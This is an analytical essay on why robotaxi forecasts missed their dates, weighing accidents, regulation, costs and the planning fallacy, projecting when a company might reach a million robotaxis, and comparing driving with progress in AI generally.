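Incentives probably made the errors larger. Specialists surveyed at a 2014 conference gave a date at least ten years later than the ones Audi and Nissan were promising. That gap is a rough measure of how much optimism public announcements add, though it also reflects which executives reporters chose to quote. The executives who answered McKinsey's 2021 survey had no product to announce, and they were also more cautious than executives had been in public in 2016, though some of that caution must have come from five more years of experience.

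### Accidents, the pandemic and permits

Executives sometimes blame missed dates on events they could not have predicted, and the Tempe crash was such an event for Uber. The company stopped all road testing the next day and did not resume for nine months. In November 2019 it was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles an hour. About a year later it gave away its self-driving unit.

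The investigators blamed the crash first on the safety driver's inattention, and then on Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its drivers. Uber's haste helped cause the delay. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

One company's accident also did not stop the others. Waymo opened its public service in Chandler, next to Tempe, 31 months after the crash there. Waymo also kept growing in San Francisco when Cruise collapsed after an accident in that city.

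The pandemic interrupted road testing in the spring of 2020, but it cannot explain the earlier missed dates, including Audi's car for 2017, nuTonomy's taxis for 2018 and most of Musk's early forecasts. Ford had already admitted in 2019 that it had been too optimistic, and Waymo opened its service in Chandler during the pandemic. At most, the disruption added some months to delays for companies that were already going to miss their 2020 and 2021 dates by years.

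Regulation is easier to test as a cause of the delays, because American states made different choices. Arizona had some of the lightest rules. From August 2015, a company could run its cars there without applying to the state's transport department, and the cars could be empty as long as someone could direct them if necessary. In March 2018 the governor began requiring companies that tested empty cars to submit a written statement, but the department had no process for checking the statements. The NTSB listed the state's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the Tempe crash.

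The first public driverless taxi service in Arizona opened more than five years after August 2015, even though permits were not the main obstacle there. For most of that time, companies kept safety drivers in their cars because the cars needed them.

California has been much stricter. Waymo went through seven approvals there between 2014 and 2023 and logged more than 13 million test miles, according to The Star's *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Yet by June 2026 Waymo had driven about 150 million of its 271 million driverless miles in California, compared with 92 million in Phoenix. Strict rules may have delayed Waymo in San Francisco, where it opened to everyone three years and eight months after Chandler. But San Francisco also has steeper, narrower and busier streets, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the delay was due to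 regulators.

Tesla is the company most likely to mention regulators, and it has the weakest case for blaming them. In February 2026 it held only California's entry-level permit, which requires a safety driver, and had not applied for another. It had logged 562 test miles with the state since 2016, and none since 2019. Under rules California was proposing, a company would need to drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it could test without one, which 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would do in ten days.

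Texas required far less of robotaxi companies. When the state first published its register on 28 May 2026, almost a year after Tesla's Austin launch, Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Both companies faced the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the difference.

Engineers at Wayve, a London start-up, also did not blame regulators. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) wrote that governments around the world had been willing to support the technology and that the underlying problem was technical. This view suited Wayve, which was offering a different technical approach, but the company could instead have blamed officials for its own delays.

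Rules mattered in narrower cases, such as Europe's slow approval of Audi's Level 3 technology. A lack of rules can also slow a company down. Axios reported in 2019 that the United States had no federal regulations for driverless cars and no agreed way to validate them, so each state had to work out its own approach.

### Why fleets stayed small

Even after the first services opened, fleets grew much more slowly than forecast. *Autonomy 2.0* (2023), which shares its main title with the earlier paper by Lyft's engineers, reports that the number of autonomous vehicles operating in California rose only from 400 in 2018 to 1,500 in 2022, despite enormous investment.

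Cost is part of the reason. A driverless taxi saves a driver's wages but adds other expenses, such as sensors. In 2021 Jain and colleagues compared published results on a standard test of how well systems find cars in a scene. A system with a single camera scored 22 percent, one with a pair of cameras 52 percent, and one with high-definition lidar 75 percent. Hand-written driving rules needed very accurate information about the car's surroundings, so companies bought the expensive sensors and could afford fewer cars. The companies also had to make and maintain detailed maps of every area they served.

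Karpathy thinks Waymo had few cars because they did not pay for themselves, though he says he has no inside knowledge of the company. He also finds an empty driver's seat "a little bit deceiving", because companies have moved people to remote centres where passengers can't see them.

The California data suggest that remote staff are a smaller expense than this implies. Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. If each stop took five minutes of staff time, the total would be about 13,500 hours, or the work of 28 full-time employees, for a fleet of some 2,100 cars. Waymo needs more people than that to cover nights and sudden peaks, and staff may also answer questions while cars are moving. But even with ten times as many employees, there would be only one for every seven or eight cars.

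Empty miles probably raised Waymo's costs. Waymo drove 47.9 percent of its California miles without a rider, so it had to pay for 1.92 miles of driving for each mile a passenger bought, up from 1.70 in the previous quarter. If the cars cost the same to run, that increase would raise its cost per paid mile by about 13 percent. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, but they usually bear much of that cost themselves.

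Forecasts of a first service came closer than forecasts of fleet size, as we would expect if cost was holding back scale. Two of the four first-service forecasts compared earlier came true, while none of the scale forecasts has. A company with a rich enough owner can lose money on a few hundred cars for years, but not on a million.

Poor reliability would produce the same pattern as expensive hardware, since every new city brings new situations. Tesla's record helps to separate the two explanations. Its taxis use cameras and no lidar, and they come off its own production lines. If expensive hardware had been the main limit on fleets, Tesla should have expanded as soon as it launched. Instead it spent almost a year with a few dozen cars in Texas. Its registrations there then rose from 42 to 1,958 in about six months, although the register overstates the working fleet, so the real growth was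 probably smaller. This suggests that reliability held Tesla back first, and that cheap cars let it expand quickly once the company trusted the software.

Slow growth also made forecasters too pessimistic. The 2023 paper concluded from the California numbers that serious commercial service was still years away, but eleven months later anyone in San Francisco could book a Waymo.

### Separating the causes

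The evidence is strongest against blaming regulators or the pandemic. Neither can have been the main cause, because Arizona had light rules and still waited five years, and many dates had already passed before the pandemic. The need for statistical proof doesn't explain the missed dates either, because companies launched without it.

The work was slow because developers had to deal with a long run of failures, first in common situations and then in rarer ones. They did not expect it to be slow because of the planning fallacy, the habit of forecasting from a plan. Together, these two causes explain more of the record than any other pair, including the errors of people who had nothing to sell.

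The public dates don't show how far executives believed their own forecasts, since an honest optimist and a salesman would both have said 2020. Telling them apart would require knowing what the same people forecast in private, and there is very little evidence of that. Christiano's three acquaintances in the industry thought it was crazy to give even odds to robotaxis in ten cities by 2023, but they were not the executives who gave the public dates. The shareholders' suit against Tesla might have produced internal forecasts, but the court dismissed it before the company had to hand any over.

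It is not yet possible to say how much cost slowed Waymo's growth, because the company improved its software, bought more cars and raised more money over the same years. It also doesn't publish what a ride costs to provide or how reliable its cars were when it decided to open each city.

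## What the record implies for new forecasts

A forecaster can use past errors to correct a new date, provided the old forecasts resemble the new one. A natural test case is forecasting when one company will have a million robotaxis in service, the number Musk gave in 2019. The correction is simple to calculate, but deciding which past forecasts are similar enough is harder, and that choice can change the date by more than ten years.

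### How long a 250-fold increase takes

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, so it would need 250 times as many to reach a million. A fleet that multiplies by g every p months would take p × ln(250) ÷ ln(g) months to grow that much.

DiMauro reported that Waymo aims to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would mean growing fivefold in about 14 months. At that pace, the formula gives 48 months for Waymo to reach a million cars, which would be in October 2030.

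Waymo's actual growth has been much slower. Estimates of its fleet in August 2025 range from about 1,800 to 2,000 cars, so it doubled every 12 to 14 months to reach 4,000 by October 2026. Growing from there to a million cars is a 250-fold increase, or just under eight doublings. Waymo would reach a million in autumn 2034 if it doubled every year, and in early 2036 if it doubled every 14 months.

All these estimates assume that a bigger fleet also adds cars faster. If Waymo added only the 255 cars a week that its 2027 target requires, it would need 75 years to reach a million. Growth in proportion to size is plausible while the fleet is small, but even at one doubling a year Waymo would have to add half a million cars in the last year, four times Tesla's stated yearly capacity for the Cybercab. The cars would also need riders, and depot workers to vacuum them and plug them in, as Stumpf points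 out. A million cars would be about 67,000 for each of Waymo's 15 American cities, though some could go to London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada, which are also in its plans (Collins, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). If each doubling took 10 percent longer than the one before, the date for reaching a million would move from 2034 to early 2038.

Tesla could pass a million robotaxis without building any more cars if unsupervised software worked on enough of the ones its customers already own. Tesla has missed every earlier date for such software, so this isn't a safe assumption, but a forecast about whether any company will reach a million has to give it some chance.

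### Stretching the promised date

The 48 months come from a company's plan, and plans for driverless cars have usually run late. One correction is to divide the time a similar past project took by the time its forecaster allowed, then multiply the new forecast by that ratio. Brin, for example, allowed Google about six and a quarter years and the project took eight, a ratio of 1.3. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class.

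| Reference class | Time taken ÷ time allowed | One company reaches a million |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's promised openings in Austin and Atlanta, and its target of 3,500 cars by 2026 | 1 | October 2030 |
| Brin's driverless cars and Christiano's ten cities | 1.3 | December 2031 |
| Median of the 12 forecasts by executives, officials and others compared earlier | At least 1.9 | May 2034 or later |
| Waymo's 2018 plan for 20,000 Jaguars, if it has 20,000 cars of any kind by the end of 2027 | 2 | October 2034 |
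| Musk's first working robotaxis | 4 | October 2042 |

The choice of reference class moves the date by 12 years. Musk's forecast is the poorest match, because he was predicting when Tesla's software would first work without supervision, and Waymo passed that point six years ago. Multiplying also exaggerates the errors of people who gave near dates. Musk allowed 20 months, so a delay of just over five years made the wait four times as long as he predicted. Adding his delay to the new date instead of multiplying gives late 2035.

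Waymo's plan for the Jaguars is the closest precedent, since the same company was promising the same thing. It is a single case, and Waymo has not yet reached 20,000 cars. But projecting from it gives nearly the same date for a million cars as projecting from Waymo's recent growth, so 2034 or 2035 is a sensible middle estimate. Any year from 2030 to the early 2040s would be unsurprising, and Waymo may never find enough riders for a fleet that size.

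It would be a mistake to also stretch the estimates based on Waymo's recent growth, because that growth already reflects most of the delays that a company leaves out of its plans. Waymo's fleet size at the end of 2027 will be a useful check, since 8,000 to 9,000 vehicles would fit the recent pace and 20,000 would fit the planned one.

### Accuracy rates from 14 to 76 percent

This set of cases is small, but studies of technology forecasts in general disagree even more. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and its horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. It counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the named date. A 48-month forecast made in October 2026 would therefore succeed if the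 event came between August 2029 and December 2031. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 or 39 percent of the time, and longer ones 14 percent.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites those success rates but found far higher accuracy in the forecasts it assessed. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior army scientists to score 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and the average accuracy was 76 percent.

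Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, anywhere in the developed world, a prototype had passed its tests, a company was selling it, or someone was using it even experimentally. By that rule, a 2016 forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 counts as correct, because Waymo had opened a service in Chandler by then. They chose this rule because the spread of a technology also depends on markets and politics. A million robotaxis is a forecast about spread, so the 76 percent is little help in judging it.

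Accuracy also varied by field. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 87 percent, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 65 percent. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had found a similar split in 100 forecasts from 1967. About 80 percent of those in computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. A robotaxi is both a computer and a vehicle, so a forecaster could justify using the higher or the lower rate.

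### How lists of failures mislead

People who want to show that forecasts fail tend to collect failed forecasts. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements by 30 people, but it includes only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters are wrong. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, raises the same problem with the famous wrong predictions about atomic energy and aircraft.

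Some famous failed forecasts are also less bad than their reputation. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of them to their original sources. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage longest in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is believable because the article contained other errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

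The estimates in a 1972 survey look much more cautious than the quotations from that period. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, only 27 percent said within 20 years, and 42 percent said it would take more than 50.

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, thinks the dates in published forecasts tend to be too early because optimists are more likely to become experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The review *Futurist predictions* found that poor forecasters rarely examined their past errors and often used a few apparent successes to promote their next predictions.

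Counting repeated statements separately gives too much weight to people who forecast often. Musk's 37 forecasts would outweigh the 12 in the reference class above, though they are evidence mostly about one man and one company. AI forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of one well-known collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer. Using one ratio for each forecaster or project is safer.

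Open misses cause a different error. Ten of the 12 ratios behind the median are only minimums, because the events have not happened or their exact dates are unclear. Dropping them would leave only Brin's forecast and one that Urmson got right, which would suggest that the industry usually delivers on time. A single very long delay affects a median less than an average, but the median will still rise as the open misses age, so the table gives it as "at least 1.9".

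A correction based on past forecasts can also go out of date. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), a review of earlier studies, found that those published before 2019 expected highly automated cars sooner than recent ones do. Doubling the wait predicted by a cautious 2025 forecast because the forecasts of 2016 were too early may therefore correct an error the forecaster has already corrected. The obstacles have also changed, because companies before 2020 were trying to make a car that could drive with nobody in it, while the leading ones now also have to build, pay for and find enough passengers for very large fleets.

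### Brooks's argument about human-level AI

In May 2019 Brooks used driverless cars to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he meant AI with human-level abilities across the board. He argued that AGI ought to be able to drive, so it must be at least as hard to achieve as driverless cars. Urmson had said those would take 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI would not arrive before 2049.

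Brooks had optimists about human-level AI in mind. In a survey at a 2018 conference, 37 percent of respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil still expected it by 2029. When readers objected that better roads could bring driverless cars sooner, Brooks replied that this didn't affect his argument. AGI would be able to do everything a driver can do and more, he reasoned, so it can't arrive before driverless cars.

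That logic holds if AGI means the ability to do everything a person can do. But under many other definitions an AI need not be able to drive, just as a blind mathematician can have human-level intelligence without being able to drive.

The logic of using self-driving forecasts to set a lower bound on AGI is stronger than the date. Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for driverless cars to spread across the roads, but the bound depends on when a machine can first drive anywhere as well as a person. That may happen long before most cars are driverless.

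Brooks also took the date for driving as fixed and deduced the date for AGI from it, but the inference works in both directions. If researchers built an AGI in 2035 by some other route, it could drive, so driving would be solved that year too. Someone with good reasons to expect AGI soon should therefore move the date for driving earlier. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on pessimistic forecasts, describes a common version of this mistake, in which people fix on one sequence of steps, notice that one step is hard, and forget that a technology needs only one path to succeed.

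Brooks's final claim, that the experts in a book by the writer Martin Ford were wildly optimistic, goes further than his premises support. The 18 experts' dates averaged about 2099, which is 30 years later than even Urmson's slowest date. That average looks early only if driving is a "very low bound," as Brooks also believed, and he gave no separate evidence for this. His own answer in the book was 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

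### Mathematics before driving

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its AI model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude showed that the answer is no. That week, driverless taxis served about 0.05% of US land area.

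This undermines the conclusion Brooks drew from his argument, though it doesn't refute the argument itself, since an AI that proves theorems but can't drive everywhere is not AGI in his sense. He wrote that if AGI was far off, nobody could yet say anything sensible about its promises or threats. But machines can acquire important abilities one at a time, and some of those abilities can change the world long before a single system has them all.

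METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) has the best measurements of how much the pace of AI progress differs between domains. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. This length was doubling about every three months for contest mathematics and about every 20 months for Tesla's driving software. If both rates lasted five years, the length would grow a millionfold for mathematics and eightfold for driving.

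METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. Its data came from Tesla owners, who may use the software only where they expect it to work well. The bigger weakness, as METR says, is that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for a comparison. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, making failures ten times rarer would take five and a half years. Karpathy recalls two or three of these tenfold improvements, or "nines", in five years, which implies about half that time or less for each, so the 20-month figure is rough.

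Even so, a gap this large makes driving a poor gauge of AI in general. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives another example. AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, yet they completed only a little over 40 percent of a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI abilities as "jagged" for this reason.

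Part of the difference is that a system searching for proofs can fail often and still be useful. If it finds a correct proof once in 100 independent attempts, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one in 300, and a computer can check each attempt and discard the bad ones. A car that completes only one trip in 100 is useless because nobody can discard the 99 failed trips.

### A warning or a special case

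Some people who followed self-driving closely see the same pattern in AI as a whole. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that the AI industry felt much like the self-driving industry of 2018. He recalled his excitement in May 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. Waymo's fleet in October 2026 was about a fifteenth of that number.

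*The AI Progress Paradox* gives a reason to expect new forecasts to be too optimistic as well. It argues that the difficulty of problems such as self-driving and AGI becomes clear only gradually, so progress can be rapid even when a solution is decades away. Karpathy drew a similar lesson from his years at Tesla. In the October 2025 interview, he said that any task where failure does a lot of damage has a large gap between demonstration and product. He included serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people.

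Lee's comparison has held up only in part. Two years after the minivan announcement, no company had opened a driverless service to the public, whereas less than two years after Lee's article, an AI system settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. But Lee was also writing about how soon AI would be useful on a large scale, which a proof does not show.

Others regard driving as a special case because its errors kill people, its hardware takes years to build and its operators need permits. Permits explain little of the delay, since Arizona required almost nothing and the first service there still took five years. Hardware explains why fleets are small, but not why the first service took so long. Hardware may also have limited the software, because a car has to carry its own computer. One reader of Christiano's account of his lost bets estimated that Tesla's chip used less than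 1 percent of the battery over ten hours of driving, and that a computer needing 100 times the power would cripple the car. AI companies that run their models in data centres don't face that limit.

The danger of errors matters most, mainly because nobody can catch a driving error in time. Christiano argued in July 2023 that driving is mostly easy but has rare moments when a mistake is disastrous, while software engineers can test and rethink their code before anyone uses it. He thought it was a mistake to assume that reliability would hold back engineering as much as it held back cars. Karpathy's example of leaked data is a fair reply for code that goes into use unchecked. The lesson from driving therefore applies best to work an AI does unchecked, and least to work that people or computers can easily check.

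Christiano also doubted that driving was an easy problem that AI should have solved early. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting, so driving might be as hard for a machine as doing science. After losing, he concluded that he had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to use, and he decided to trust sceptical starting assumptions a little more.

He made only a small adjustment, still giving a 30 percent chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert would. That was roughly the chance he now thought he should have given the ten cities. But he had studied AI for thousands of hours, far longer than he had studied cars, and while people in self-driving had tended to think 30 percent was too high for the cars, the AI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for AI.

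This is a real difference between the two cases if experts' private views are a better guide than executives' announcements. But it is weaker than it looks, because Christiano chose which researchers to respect, and people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not tell the experts' predictions from non-experts', or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.
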